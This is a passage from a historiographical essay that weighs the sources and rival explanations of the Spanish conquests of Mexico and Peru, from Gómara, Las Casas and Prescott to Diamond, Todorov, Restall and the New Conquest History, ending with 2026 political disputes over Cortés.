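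Prescott was less careful with a story from Peru in which the interpreter Felipillo falls in love with one of Atahualpa's women and lies to Pizarro about Atahualpa's intentions in order to get rid of him. Wagner traces Prescott's version to Oviedo. Gómara printed the story in 1552, when Oviedo's account was still unpublished, so he probably heard it elsewhere. Neither Xerez nor Pedro Sancho, who succeeded him as Pizarro's secretary, mentions it. That doesn't prove the story false, because both maintained that the danger from Atahualpa was real and neither would have wanted to report that a jealous interpreter had made it up. But there is good reason to want better evidence, because the story shifts much of the blame for Atahualpa's execution from the men who ordered it to a young Andean.

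Prescott knew that the Spaniards had not fought alone. In his account of the end of the siege of Tenochtitlan, he wrote that "the Indian empire was in a manner conquered by Indians", but in the same passage he described them as acting "under the direction of European sagacity and science". He treated the allies as manpower for plans the Spaniards made. He also structured his books around a hero's career, and Dyck calls the many histories that kept this structure the "Prescottian tradition".

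### Why the copies don't add up

Robertson and Prescott took Cuauhtemoc's remark under torture directly or indirectly from Gómara, so their accounts add no independent support for it. Gómara was ten years old and in Castile when Tenochtitlan fell, though he could have heard the remark from Tapia or another veteran. Díaz, who was with the army, describes the torture but doesn't mention the remark.

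The later books add no evidence because they copy earlier accounts. Suppose a witness is three times as likely to report an event if it happened as if it didn't. His report then multiplies the odds that it happened by three. A second witness of the same quality, reporting independently, multiplies them by three again, for a total factor of nine. A historian who copies the first witness would have written the same sentence whether the event happened or not, so even ten such books would leave the odds unchanged.

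Repetition by several authors can also hide how weak the original source is. Cervantes de Salazar writes in places that he is copying Gómara, who was copying Motolinía, and Motolinía reached Mexico three years after the siege.

Copyists are still useful where they depart from their main source. Gómara followed Cortés's letters for much of the war, but he blamed the rising in Tenochtitlan mainly on the killings at Toxcatl, which Cortés never mentioned. He must have learned of them from someone else. When a historian like Prescott compares several accounts and rejects one, his judgement is also useful, though it isn't new testimony.

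Garcilaso de la Vega told a story about a veteran of Peru who met Gómara in Valladolid and complained about a false passage in Gómara's book. Gómara blamed the men who had given him biased reports. The veteran replied that historians should have the judgement not to use such reports.

### Jared Diamond at Cajamarca

Jared Diamond, an American scientist, wrote *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) to explain why Europeans conquered other continents. He opened his main argument with Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa at Cajamarca, as an example of how it happened. He listed steel weapons, horses, disease, political organisation and writing among the causes. The book won a Pulitzer Prize and has probably introduced more people to Pizarro than any other modern work.

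Diamond went back to eyewitnesses instead of copying Prescott, although he recommended Prescott's *Peru* as a classic. He quoted every Spanish witness discussed earlier except Trujillo: Hernando Pizarro, Pedro Pizarro, Xerez, Mena, Estete and Ruiz de Arce.

Diamond joined the conquistadors' words into one continuous story told by "we", without marking who wrote which sentence. A reader therefore can't tell that the description of Spaniards wetting themselves in terror comes from Pedro Pizarro, who wrote it 39 years later, or that Xerez, the governor's secretary, was writing to glorify his employer. The method also hides disagreements, such as the number of Andean dead. The story gives Mena's figure of six or seven thousand, but Xerez's was 2,000. Diamond also calls Pedro a brother of Francisco, though he was a more distant relative.

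Most of the claims Diamond leaves untested concern the size and nature of the fight. One of the Spaniards guessed that Atahualpa's camp held more than 80,000 men, and Diamond repeats that number in his own voice as the size of the army that 168 Spaniards faced, though most of the army stayed outside the town. He includes Hernando's admission that the people in the square were unarmed, yet treats their slaughter as a measure of Spanish military power. He uses no Andean account and does not ask whether six men who had lived in the same camp were independent witnesses.

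Diamond anticipated two objections. To show that Cajamarca was no fluke, he cited four later battles in which small groups of Spanish horsemen beat thousands of Incas. These battles are better evidence than an ambush, though the numbers again come from Spaniards. He also conceded that indigenous allies had helped, but argued that many joined only after unaided Spaniards had shown that resistance was hopeless. That argument fits Tlaxcala poorly, because Cortés already had indigenous allies when he fought there, and the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for wanting help against the Mexica.

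According to Dyck, R. Alan Covey links such modern accounts to Prescott's. Writers no longer explain the conquest by race, but they still build the story around a few Spaniards facing tens of thousands of Inca soldiers. Covey gives examples that fit the technological explanation less well, such as Incas who captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder.

### Las Casas at court and abroad

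Las Casas had held an encomienda himself, but he gave it up in 1514 and spent the next fifty years campaigning against the system. He wrote the first version of the *Brevísima relación* in 1542, when Charles V was consulting advisers on reform, and that November the king issued his laws against inherited encomiendas. By 1552 the king had given way on much of this reform, and captains were asking to make new conquests. Las Casas printed the book in Seville so that Prince Philip would read it and persuade his father to refuse the captains' requests.

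Las Casas also had a personal quarrel with Gómara. Around 1520 Las Casas had tried to found a peaceful colony at Cumaná, on the coast of Venezuela, and failed. Gómara told the story under the heading "The death of many Spaniards" and concluded that Las Casas had then become a friar without increasing the king's revenue.

In the *Brevísima relación*, Las Casas claimed that Spaniards had killed more than twelve million people in forty years, and he thought the true number was above fifteen million. His figures don't add up. He wrote that Hispaniola's population had fallen from three million to two hundred, that Spaniards had killed over four million people in New Spain, and that Alvarado and his brothers had killed four or five million in Guatemala. Those three places account for nearly all of the twelve million, but he also counted millions of deaths in Peru and elsewhere. He said little about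 disease, which killed huge numbers of people.

Las Casas is much more reliable on some places than on others. He lived in Hispaniola and saw Spaniards massacre people in Cuba while he was a chaplain there. He never reached Peru, as Wagner notes, so he relied on other people's reports. His totals are useless as counts, but many of the abuses he described also appear in residencias and royal inquiries.

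Spain's enemies soon found uses for the book:

| Date | Edition | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1578–1579 | Dutch and French | The Dutch revolt; the French title page offers the book as a warning to the Low Countries |
| 1583 | English | Growing hostility between England and Spain |
| 1598 | Latin, Frankfurt | Published by the De Bry family with seventeen engravings |
| 1646 | Spanish, Barcelona | Catalonia in revolt against Philip IV |
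| 1656 | English, as *The Tears of the Indians* | Dedicated to Oliver Cromwell during a war with Spain |
| 1898 | English, New York | The Spanish-American War |

The reported death toll grew with retelling. Las Casas went no higher than fifteen million. In 1581 William of Orange, the leader of the Dutch revolt, accused the Spaniards of killing more than twenty million people in the Indies. The translator of 1656 put "above twenty millions" on his title page, and the New York publisher of 1898 printed 20,000,000.

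Theodor de Bry, a Protestant engraver from Liège, engraved scenes of the conquest based on Las Casas's text. Neither he nor the artist who probably drew them had been to America. Textbooks still print their pictures of Spaniards burning, hanging and dismembering naked people, often as if they were evidence. A picture printed beside a passage from Las Casas does not independently corroborate it.

### Was the Black Legend a legend?

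Julián Juderías, a translator at Spain's foreign ministry, made the phrase "Black Legend" famous with *La leyenda negra y la verdad histórica* (1914). He argued that foreigners had for centuries described Spain as cruel, ignorant and fanatical, exaggerated whatever supported this picture, and ignored Spanish achievements. His complaint covered the Inquisition and Philip II as well as the conquest.

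Juderías was right that Protestants and rebels had used Las Casas as propaganda, as the title pages show. But William of Orange's motives do not make the accusations false, and Cortés's own side reported thousands of dead at Cholula.

The best-known argument over this was between two American historians, Benjamin Keen and Lewis Hanke. In *The Black Legend Revisited* (1969), Keen argued that the accusations were largely accurate once the rhetoric was removed, so the Black Legend was not a legend. He thought that historians who stressed Spain's humane laws had created a "White Legend". He particularly had in mind Hanke, who had written *The Spanish Struggle for Justice in the Conquest of America* (1949), about Las Casas and other Spaniards who challenged the conquest.

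Hanke answered in 1971 with *A Modest Proposal for a Moratorium on Grand Generalizations*. He argued that Spaniards had disagreed deeply among themselves and that historians had read too few of the documents to judge a whole nation, though he did not deny the cruelty. Keen replied the same year that the laws Hanke admired had done little to stop the exploitation.

Keen and Hanke were largely discussing different things. Keen was mostly concerned with what Spaniards such as Alvarado did to indigenous people, and Hanke with what some Spaniards, such as Las Casas, said about it. The evidence supports Keen on the killings and forced labour. It does not support the claim that Spain was uniquely cruel, which a book about Spanish crimes can't establish without comparing Spain with other empires.

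### The premise they share

Gómara ended his general history of the Indies with a chapter praising Spaniards, in which he declared that no people had ever subdued so much land so quickly. Las Casas compared the Spaniards to starving wolves and lions among gentle sheep. The two men disagreed about whether the Spaniards deserved praise or damnation, but both presented them as the people who determined what happened. Dyck points out that later writers cast indigenous people either as barbarous enemies who had no chance or as victims of Spanish cruelty.

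Both men knew about the indigenous allies. Gómara wrote that 200,000 of them were at the siege of Tenochtitlan, but still gave the credit to Spain. Las Casas wrote that Alvarado took ten or twenty thousand conquered Indians to war and let them eat their prisoners because he gave them no food. He presented even these soldiers as Alvarado's victims. A free city like Tlaxcala, which chose to help destroy Tenochtitlan, reduced the glory Gómara wanted for Spaniards and undercut the claim of Indian innocence that Las Casas needed to win his case at court.

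Modern scholars have often argued within the same limits. Colorado (2015) recalls Duverger's account of a lively quarrel at a 1935 congress in Seville over whether Cortés or his soldiers deserved credit for the conquest. The quarrel was between admirers of Gómara, whom their opponents considered elitist, and admirers of Díaz, whom the other side called populist.

### The quarrel in 2025 and 2026

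Politicians still disagree about the conquest along these lines. In March 2019 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, wrote to Pope Francis and King Felipe VI about the abuses of the conquest. The pope asked forgiveness for those the Church had committed, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Historia de un deshielo* (2026), but the king did not reply. López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, therefore did not invite Felipe to her inauguration in 2024.

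Relations improved in the autumn of 2025, when Spain's foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, spoke of "pain and injustice" towards indigenous peoples. On 16 March 2026 King Felipe went further and acknowledged "much abuse", but warned against judging the past by present values. *Spain's king acknowledges 'much abuse' in the conquest of the Americas* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, notes that this was not a formal apology. It also mentions that Spaniards and their indigenous allies defeated the Aztecs together, which few politicians mentioned.

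In May, Isabel Díaz Ayuso, the conservative president of the Madrid region, attended a homage to Cortés in Mexico City. The archdiocese had cancelled a Mass planned for the occasion, and indigenous protesters gathered outside the cathedral. The composer Nacho Cano said that without Cortés there would be no Mexico, according to La Nación's *El provocador viaje de Díaz Ayuso para homenajear al conquistador español* (2026). President Sheinbaum, quoted in El Español's *Ayuso responde a la presidenta de México sobre la conquista de América* (2026), answered that those who tried to vindicate "Hernán Cortés and his atrocities" were destined for defeat. Both Cano and Sheinbaum treated Cortés as the man in charge of the conquest. Historians complained that the speakers had left out the Cholula massacre, according to La Región's *Ayuso desata una tormenta política en México al homenajear a Hernán Cortés*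 (2026).

King Felipe VI met Sheinbaum in Mexico City on 25 June, during the World Cup. The next day, according to Rotativo's *Sheinbaum le exigió a Felipe VI el reconocimiento de los pueblos originarios* (2026), she said that Mexico's request for an apology still stood, and that Felipe had listened and suggested a session on indigenous peoples at the Ibero-American summit in Madrid that November. She sent her foreign minister to the summit, and Periódico Zócalo's *Sheinbaum explica al rey Felipe VI su ausencia en Cumbre Iberoamericana* (2026) reports that she wrote to the king to explain her absence.

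## Did the Spaniards win by superior thinking or communication?

Some writers have attributed the Spanish victories to differences in how the two sides thought. In the eighteenth century the French philosopher Montesquieu, who had read Solís, argued that superstition had deprived the Mexican and Inca empires of their strength. He wrote that if a Descartes had come to Mexico a hundred years before Cortés and taught people that nature follows laws, Cortés could never have destroyed the empire with a handful of men. Montaigne had earlier attributed the result to tricks, metal, guns, horses and surprise. Tzvetan Todorov, a Bulgarian-born literary theorist who worked in Paris, compares the two explanations in *The Morality of Conquest* (1984) and sides with Montesquieu.

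Todorov had already made the best-known modern case for a mental cause of the Spanish victory in *The Conquest of America*, first published in French in 1982. He did not admire the conquistadors. He dedicates the book to a Maya woman devoured by dogs and describes himself as more of a moralist than a historian in the opening pages of a Spanish edition, *La conquista de América* (2024). Kirkus Reviews (1984) found originality and passion in the book, along with "a fair amount of intellectual hocus-pocus".

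### Todorov's argument

1. People communicate with one another, but they also communicate with the world, by reading the will of the gods, nature and tradition.
2. The Mexica relied mainly on reading the world. Faced with something new, they asked "How are we to know?", and when tradition gave no answer, they froze.
3. Cortés concentrated on people and asked "What are we to do?" He looked for interpreters, found out who hated whom, and staged scenes to control what others believed about him.
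4. Writing helps to explain the difference. People without it depend on memory and ritual, which makes it harder for them to improvise.
5. The side that controlled communication won.

Todorov accepted that weapons, disease and the empire's enemies also mattered, but he thought communication decided how well each side used its chances. He ranked three peoples to support the point about writing. By his account, the Incas, who had no writing, believed most firmly that the Spaniards were gods. The Mexica, who had painted books, believed it for a while, and the Maya, whose script recorded sounds, did not.

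### The evidence for paralysis

The story that Moctezuma froze comes mostly from Book 12 of the Florentine Codex and from Durán's history, both written a generation or more after the defeat. In *Burying the White Gods*, Townsend calls Todorov's book the best-known work that analyses such passages while ignoring their context.

Todorov thought that Nahuas had probably invented the omens afterwards, but argued that only people who needed every event to have been foretold would have done so. But Spaniards read signs too. In Todorov's own first chapter, Columbus sees God's hand in the movement of the waves and in the wreck of his ship on Christmas Eve, yet reading signs did not stop him from crossing an ocean. Díaz recalled that a soldier called Botello, a reputed astrologer, warned that nobody would survive unless the army left Tenochtitlan on a particular night in June 1520, which it did.

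Tlaxcala is a harder case for the theory. The Tlaxcalans spoke the same language as the Mexica, shared many of their gods, and painted the same kind of books. They fought the Spaniards almost as soon as they met them, then negotiated an alliance. Nahua culture clearly did not leave people unable to respond. Most of the army that took Tenochtitlan shared that culture, so any handicap it created in war would have affected both sides.

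### Painted reports and spies

Moctezuma's recorded actions suggest that he did more than consult the gods. According to Townsend, all the sources agree that he had the coast watched after a Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, court painters recorded the numbers of men, boats and horses.

In Book 12, Moctezuma receives constant reports, with some messengers arriving as others leave. That passage belongs to the less reliable first half of the book, but two Spaniards support it. Cortés wrote that Moctezuma's messengers were present in every town on his route. Díaz remembered that by the time the army reached the capital, Moctezuma had heard so much about the Spaniards' usual sermon that he asked them not to repeat it. In almost every account except Cortés's, Moctezuma also learned of Narváez's landing before the Spaniards did and told them about it. Inside Mexico, then, the Mexica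 usually had better information than Cortés, who depended on very few interpreters in a city where everyone could watch him.

It is harder to say why Moctezuma let the Spaniards in. Townsend argues that he knew by then that the Spaniards won battles in open country. Heavy losses just outside his capital would have shown his subjects that the Mexica could no longer protect them. Gómara gave a similar reason, that Moctezuma feared a rising by the Otomi, the Tlaxcalans and many others. Neither writer had access to Moctezuma's thoughts, and letting the Spaniards in turned out very badly for him. But on either account he was considering how people would react, even if he misjudged the political risk.

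### Learning during the siege

Mexica warriors changed their methods quickly once the war began. Townsend collects examples from both sides' accounts:

- They made extra-long spears and sometimes surprised a horseman, killed the horse and pulled down the rider.
- Canoe crews learned to zigzag so that gunners could not aim at them, and once lured two Spanish ships into shallow water and captured them.
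- They secretly opened a dike to trap the attackers on an island that had only one causeway.
- They tried to make use of captured crossbowmen, either by forcing them to shoot at other Spaniards or by having them give lessons, but the bolts went astray.
- They captured a cannon, had no powder or shot for it, and sank it in the lake so that the Spaniards could not get it back.

The Spaniards built a catapult on a platform in the marketplace, and accounts from both sides agree that this attempt to win by intimidation failed. Cortés wrote, in an account reprinted in the American Historical Association's *Spaniards construct catapult battering ram*, that he hoped the mere sight of it would make people surrender. It did not, and his carpenters could not get it to work. The Nahua account in Book 12 describes the stone falling behind the market while the Spaniards argued and jabbed their fingers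 in one another's faces.

All this happened after Moctezuma's death, when other men were in charge, and someone defending Todorov could point that out. But this defence turns a theory about a civilisation into one about a single ruler's decisions over a few months.

### How good a communicator was Cortés?

Cortés's reputation as a master of communication rests largely on his own account. In *Defeat*, a chapter of her book *Aztecs*, the historian Inga Clendinnen (2014) points out that the usual story of resourceful Spaniards and indecisive natives echoes his report to the king. She thinks he systematically exaggerated his control over both Spaniards and Indians.

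Cortés did look for interpreters, and his allies' records confirm that he exploited the empire's divisions. But he could not have done so without Malintzin, who grew up in the culture that was supposedly bad at this kind of communication. Todorov himself noticed that indigenous people learned Spanish quickly, while the Spaniards were much slower to learn indigenous languages.

Cortés also used force where the theory stresses persuasion. He told the king that he had burned more than ten villages in Tlaxcala before the Tlaxcalans made peace. After the flight from Tenochtitlan, Spaniards burned towns that had received Mexica envoys, and three local lords then promised never to receive any again. The Mexica also negotiated, offering a year's relief from tribute to subjects who refused to join the Spaniards, but Townsend thinks this was a weak inducement when horsemen with lances were riding through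 the town.

Cortés failed to persuade the defenders of Tenochtitlan. He told them that he would never leave and that nobody remained to bring them food or help. In the passage of his Third Letter published as *Cortes tries to take Tenochtitlan*, he admits that this was in vain and that he saw no way to end the war without "utterly destroying both them and their city".

### Clendinnen's two ways of war

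Clendinnen offered a different cultural explanation in *Fierce and Unnatural Cruelty* (1991). Mexica warriors thought it best to fight face to face against an opponent of similar standing, and their greatest prize was a captive. Spaniards were content to kill from a distance, and starving a city was an ordinary part of European war. Each side found the other's conduct shameful. They also had different ideas of how a war should end, which helps explain why Cortés kept expecting a surrender that did not come.

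Other writers have claimed, more crudely, that the Mexica lost because they fought to take prisoners while the Spaniards fought to kill. *A reevaluation of the role of war captives in the Aztec Empire* notes that recent scholarship has challenged many of the assumptions behind this claim. Clendinnen's findings, as Townsend summarises them, also count against it. Mexica warriors despised the Spaniards and, when they had the chance, killed them as they killed criminals, with a blow to the back of the head. They sacrificed some within sight of the Spanish lines, mainly to terrify the others. Clendinnen found no evidence that they planned this campaign by astrology or sacred signs. Warriors did try to drag Cortés away alive at Xochimilco, which may have saved his life, but an enemy commander is worth capturing in most wars.

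Coggle's *7 myths of the spanish conquest 3* reproduces a passage in which Restall gives two reasons not to put too much weight on the contrast between Spanish and native ways of war. Both sides killed from a distance, slaughtered non-combatants and staged public executions, so the contrast covers only part of the fighting. It also fits the Mexica much better than the Maya or Mixtecs, and hardly fits Andeans at all, so it can't explain the Spanish victory in Peru.

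Dodds Pennock (2022), however, argues in *A warlike culture?* that religion was so much a part of Mexica life that historians can hardly separate it from everyday activity. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the Mexica as purely practical soldiers. A warrior could pray for victory and make a longer spear on the same day, and Spaniards also combined prayer with practical preparation.

### Double mistaken identity

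James Lockhart described the encounter between Nahuas and Spaniards as "double mistaken identity". Each side assumed that something in the other's culture was the same as the thing it resembled in their own, and did not notice that the other side understood it differently. Nahuas called horses deer, and Cortés called temples mosques. If Moctezuma really gave a speech of lavish courtesy, the Spaniards took it as a transfer of sovereignty. In *The Conquest of Mexico* (London Review of Books), Michael Wood describes a legal culture and a ceremonial one that misunderstood each other, though they shared many assumptions.

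Lockhart's account counts against Todorov's because it means the Spaniards also misread what they saw. They could still act effectively, since Cortés did not need to understand Nahua kingship to hold a king hostage. But because both sides made the mistake Lockhart describes, it cannot explain why one side won.

Restall objects to the myth that Cortés understood everyone and manipulated them, and to the opposite myth that the two peoples understood nothing of each other and that this doomed the natives. He thinks indigenous people usually understood soon enough what the Spaniards wanted. According to Dyck, Restall also rejects explanations that rank societies by their writing systems. Todorov's scale predicts resistance badly. The Incas, at the bottom of it, kept an independent state for almost forty years after Cajamarca, while the Mexica lost their city less than two years after Cortés first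 arrived there.

### Diamond, Pizarro and literacy

Jared Diamond's argument about writing differs from Todorov's because it concerns information, not ways of thinking. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* he asks why Atahualpa entered the square at Cajamarca. Diamond writes that Spaniards had been conquering parts of Panama since about 1510, but the Incas heard nothing of them until Pizarro first landed on their coast in 1527. Atahualpa had no reports of similar invasions elsewhere. The Spaniards knew about many distant peoples and thousands of years of history from books, and Pizarro modelled his ambush on what Cortés had done to Moctezuma.

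Diamond knew that Pizarro could not read, and claimed only that he belonged to a literate tradition. Others could have told Pizarro what was in books, but he hardly needed them because he had been in the Americas for thirty years. Even before Cortés reached Mexico, captains in the Caribbean and Panama commonly seized local chiefs and held them for gold or obedience. The fall of Tenochtitlan was only eleven years old, recent enough for the story to travel by word of mouth. A reader makes this last point in the discussion below Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and adds that the Spaniards kidnapped the Aztec ruler too, even though the Aztecs had writing.

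Atahualpa knew without books that enemies capture rulers, because his own generals had just captured his brother Huascar. If Hernando Pizarro reported him correctly, Atahualpa's mistake came from a captain who had seen the Spaniards and judged that they could not fight, and writing that judgement down would not have made it more accurate.

Writing did help the Spaniards over months and years. Letters, contracts and royal licences let them raise money and men across an ocean, and print spread the news of treasure. Townsend notes that the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired gold and other works from Mexico in Brussels in the summer of 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell. Printed reports of Peruvian gold appeared in Seville in 1534. This is good evidence that writing helped build an empire, but not that it decided what happened in the square at Cajamarca.

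The Incas soon learned how to fight the newcomers. Dyck reports Covey's examples of captured horses and of gunpowder made by Spanish prisoners. Pedro Pizarro, who fought in the war of 1536, also described warriors who threw weighted cords to tangle the horses' legs, and defenders at Ollantaytambo who flooded the plain so that horses could not charge. He wrote 35 years later, but he had no reason to exaggerate his enemies' cleverness. Manco's commanders also trapped Spanish relief columns in mountain gorges and destroyed them. Within four years of Cajamarca, they had worked out that horses were dangerous mainly on flat ground. The Incas still failed to take Cuzco or Lima, so learning quickly was not enough to win.

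### Experience and ships

In *The Morality of Conquest*, Todorov asks why beardless men with a strange religion did not confuse the Spaniards as much as bearded ones confused the Indians. One good answer is that by 1519 Spaniards had been meeting such people for 27 years. Cortés had lived in the Caribbean for about fifteen years and had taken part in the conquest of Cuba. He arrived in Mexico with habits others had developed in the Caribbean, such as looking for interpreters, taking chiefs hostage and using one community against another.

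Moctezuma had nothing similar to draw on. Durán wrote that Moctezuma had wise men search their books and traditions for some account of the strangers, and that they found nothing. Durán's informants were speaking long afterwards, but the result is easy to believe, because the Mexica kept good records of the world they knew and had no earlier contact with Spain.

The Spaniards also knew the way home and could send for men, horses and powder, while no Mexica army could threaten Seville or stop ships from leaving it. This probably affected the allies' decisions during the siege. After the Spanish defeat on the causeway in June 1521, many of the allies withdrew. Historians usually say they came back because Mexica priests had promised a great victory within eight days and it did not happen. Townsend points out that Cortés, in his letter, reports news of another ship at Veracruz, with powder and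 crossbows to prove it, and in the next sentence says that the surrounding country came over to him. The order of the two sentences cannot prove that the ship was the reason. But an ally choosing a side had to consider which side could replace its losses, and by then only the Spaniards could do so from outside Mexico.

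## The New Conquest History and its critics

Several of Todorov's critics, including Townsend and Restall, belong to the New Conquest History, a school that restored indigenous and African participants to accounts of the conquest. The school grew out of research on documents that hardly mention the conquest.

### From Nahuatl wills to the wars

In the early 1970s James Lockhart, who had just traced the lives of Pizarro's men at Cajamarca, began learning Nahuatl to read what Nahuas had written for one another under Spanish rule. Dyck points out that Mexican scholars had laid the groundwork. Lockhart and his students translated local records, and a handbook on the University of Oregon website has chapters on the wills, censuses, painted genealogies, land titles and annals they used. Lockhart called the method the New Philology. In *A History of the New Philology and the New Philology in History*,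 Restall (2003) dates the method's first phase, which focused mainly on Nahuatl, to 1976–1992. Between 1992 and 1998 it spread to southern Mesoamerica and to documents in Maya languages.

A will that leaves a field to a daughter is evidence of who could own land, and its vocabulary is evidence of whether the language had changed. Unlike a conquistador's account, it wasn't written to persuade the king that the writer had won a war. According to the obituary *James Marvin Lockhart (1933-2014)*, Lockhart found almost no change in the Nahuas' language or ideas between 1519 and about 1540. This suggests that most of them kept living within their own altepetl much as before for a generation after the war began. The evidence for those two decades is thin, though, because few Nahuas could yet write in the alphabet.

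In the 1990s historians began to read archival papers on the wars themselves in the same critical way. They also studied regions other than central Mexico and Cuzco, the only areas most earlier histories had covered.

### More than swapping heroes and villains

Las Casas had already turned the conquistadors from heroes into villains, but he still portrayed them as the people who controlled events. The newer historians ask who joined each campaign, what they wanted, and what happened to them afterwards. Rinke, for instance, rejects both the picture of noble Spaniards fighting Mesoamerican cannibals and that of Spanish monsters destroying innocents.

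Lovell, Lutz and Kramer apply the method to Guatemala. They quote Spanish accounts and the Memorial de Sololá, a Kaqchikel Maya chronicle, at length and point out inconsistencies in both. They also doubt the story of Tecún Umán, whom many Maya activists honour as a symbol of resistance, which shows that they are not merely looking for indigenous heroes.

Restall does not always hold to this standard. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, an article published by Oxford University Press for the anniversary in 2021, he writes that Aztec civilisation was no more militaristic or bloody than Europe's, "and arguably less so". One reader asked in the comments how a besieging army that was 99 per cent indigenous could support that claim. The army's makeup cannot support it, and ranking civilisations by bloodshed is close to the old argument, with Europe now ranked as the bloodier.

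### Restall's seven myths

The school's best-known book, *Seven myths of the Spanish conquest* (Restall, 2003), began as a response to things Restall's own students believed. It gives each myth a chapter. Restall used "myth" to mean something fictitious that people commonly take to be wholly or partly true.

| Myth | Restall's answer |
|---|---|
| Exceptional men | Columbus, Cortés and Pizarro mostly did what other captains were doing |
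| The king's army | The men were armed investors, not paid and trained royal soldiers |
| The white conquistador | Indigenous fighters vastly outnumbered Spaniards, and many Africans fought too |
| Completion | Spanish control was patchy, and resistance continued for centuries |
| (Mis)communication | The two sides did not understand each other perfectly, but misunderstanding did not doom the losers |
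| Native desolation | Epidemics killed enormous numbers, but indigenous communities and cultures survived |
| Superiority | The Spaniards did not win because theirs was the better civilisation |

Restall's explanation for the Spanish victories includes disease, divisions among indigenous peoples and the steel sword. He adds that people fighting on their own land, with families and crops to protect, had more reason to compromise than the Spaniards did. He therefore accepts steel and germs, two of the causes Diamond made famous, and mainly disputes how much they explain.

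### What Spain controlled in 1521 and 1533

The myth of completion goes back to petitioners who told the king that their conquests were finished. In his article, Restall estimates that there were about a thousand Spaniards at the end of the siege of Tenochtitlan. They held the ruined city and a few towns such as Veracruz. Elsewhere in the old empire, they depended on lords who had their own warriors. Restall thinks Texcoco and Tlaxcala were best placed to take over the region.

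Large parts of what is now Mexico had never belonged to the Aztec empire. The Purépecha kingdom of Michoacán, to the west, had defeated Aztec armies. Its ruler accepted Spanish overlordship in 1522 but kept collecting tribute until Nuño de Guzmán executed him in 1530. Spaniards had not yet invaded Guatemala, and they had no settlement in Yucatán.

Restall would date the conquest period from 1517 to 1547, the year the Spaniards put down a major Maya uprising in Yucatán. Any end date is partly a matter of choice, since Nojpetén, the island capital of the last independent Maya kingdom, did not fall until 1697.

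In Peru the Spaniards entered Cuzco in November 1533, but Atahualpa's generals still had armies in the north. Sebastián de Belalcázar marched against them with thousands of Cañari warriors. When Pedro de Alvarado arrived from Guatemala in 1534, after a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes, he found that Almagro had already founded a Spanish town, Santiago de Quito, in the region he had hoped to claim. Manco's rising and the state at Vilcabamba came later. In southern Chile the Mapuche, who had stopped the Incas, also kept their independence from Spain.

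Covey extends the story to the 1570s, when Viceroy Toledo's government rewrote Inca history, burned land titles and moved Andean people into new settlements. He considers these measures as much a part of the conquest as the battles.

The argument that the conquest was incomplete can go too far. In *Debunking Columbus*, a favourable review of Restall's book, Jopp accepts that the Spaniards took the core areas quickly and that the long conflicts were mainly on the edges. The Mexica never won Tenochtitlan back. If every later revolt and act of everyday resistance counts against completion, hardly any conquest in history was complete, and the term is of little use.

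### What Restall changed his mind about

By 2017 Restall thought his book "didn't go far enough". He told Publishers Weekly (*Questioning the Conquest*, 2017) that he had decided to concentrate on a single myth, Moctezuma's supposed surrender on 8 November 1519. He read accounts in several European languages because he had noticed the story changed as translators and later writers repeated it. Scholars who kept to sixteenth-century Spanish sources missed those changes.

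For the 2021 edition, Restall left the original chapters unchanged and put his corrections in an afterword. He admitted that he had trusted some sources too easily, including Díaz's description of the Valley of Mexico and Sahagún's work on Nahua culture. He also regretted using "involuntary mistress" for interpreters such as Malintzin, when "teenage sex slave" would have been more accurate. His objection to the phrase "native allies" is also in the afterword.

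The change of wording about Malintzin affects the historical account as well as its tone. Calling her a "mistress" makes her position sound like a relationship and hides how little choice she had about interpreting for Cortés.

### The range of recent books

Carballo spends half of *Collision of Worlds* (2020) on Mesoamerica and Iberia before they met, and finds parallels in their cities, religious customs and warrior cultures. The war takes up about 90 of his 279 pages. In *Conquistadors and Aztecs*, Rinke keeps closer to the traditional sequence of events but treats Cortés as a typical minor nobleman looking for advancement. He names the interpreters and includes the women who cooked, carried and spied. Dyck thinks Rinke has written one of the most inclusive accounts so far, though he notes that Rinke gives the Mexica, but not the Spaniards, a chapter of cultural background.

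Covey calls *Inca Apocalypse* (2020) an "apocalyptic history" because both Spaniards and Andeans looked for supernatural signs that their world was ending. The book also shows Inca noblewomen making alliances and holding political power. For some other campaigns, it is harder to describe what indigenous people did. Lovell had so few indigenous records of Alvarado's march to Quito that Alvarado remained the central character of *Death in the Snow* (2022), even though the book is about the harm he did.

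Giovanna Montenegro's *German Conquistadors in Venezuela* (2022) follows the Welsers, a German banking family who governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556. Dyck complains that she leaves out the country's earlier history, so the Germans seem to arrive in a place with no past. The two most recent works already discussed focus on texts rather than battles: Townsend's 2025 collection on early Nahuatl writing, and Cañizares-Esguerra and Masters's 2026 study of petitions and royal decrees.

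### Were the myths already dead?

The art historian Samuel Edgerton thought Restall was attacking opinions that nobody held. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), he wrote that earlier revisionists had dissected most of the myths by 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's voyage. Few modern readers, he said, would admit to thinking Indians inferior, and Restall had resorted to comic-book stereotypes to find anyone who believed the myths.

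Edgerton was right that much of the criticism was older than Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. But in its trade review of the book, Publishers Weekly described the view that superior European technology and organisation had overwhelmed Native American civilisations as the "historical consensus". A writer for ICT, a Native American news outlet, also assumed that people still learned the clichés. Edgerton, a university academic, himself went on to defend the myth of exceptional men. He argued that most of Cortés's and Pizarro's followers came from Extremadura, in western Spain, where every young man grew up riding horses, and that they had a self-confidence typical of the Renaissance.

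His evidence for it is weak. Of Pizarro's 168 men at Cajamarca, 106 were on foot, and Cortés had sailed with only 16 horses. Edgerton also asked whether, by Restall's reasoning, many other artists could have painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling. Nobody else painted it, but several other captains seized rulers and recruited local enemies, as Cortés had. Still, some experienced captains failed badly. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, lost almost everyone on his 1528 expedition to Florida. Restall can show that Cortés's methods were ordinary, but this doesn't establish that an ordinary captain would have succeeded in Mexico, so it is still unclear how much Cortés's own skill mattered.

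Edgerton is more persuasive on horses. He objected that Restall credited the sword too much and the mounted lancer too little, and he compared the lancer to a Soviet T-34 tank. He was wrong to say that indigenous people had no effective defence, since the Mexica used long spears and Manco's men flooded a plain. But they needed these defences because cavalry was so dangerous on open ground.

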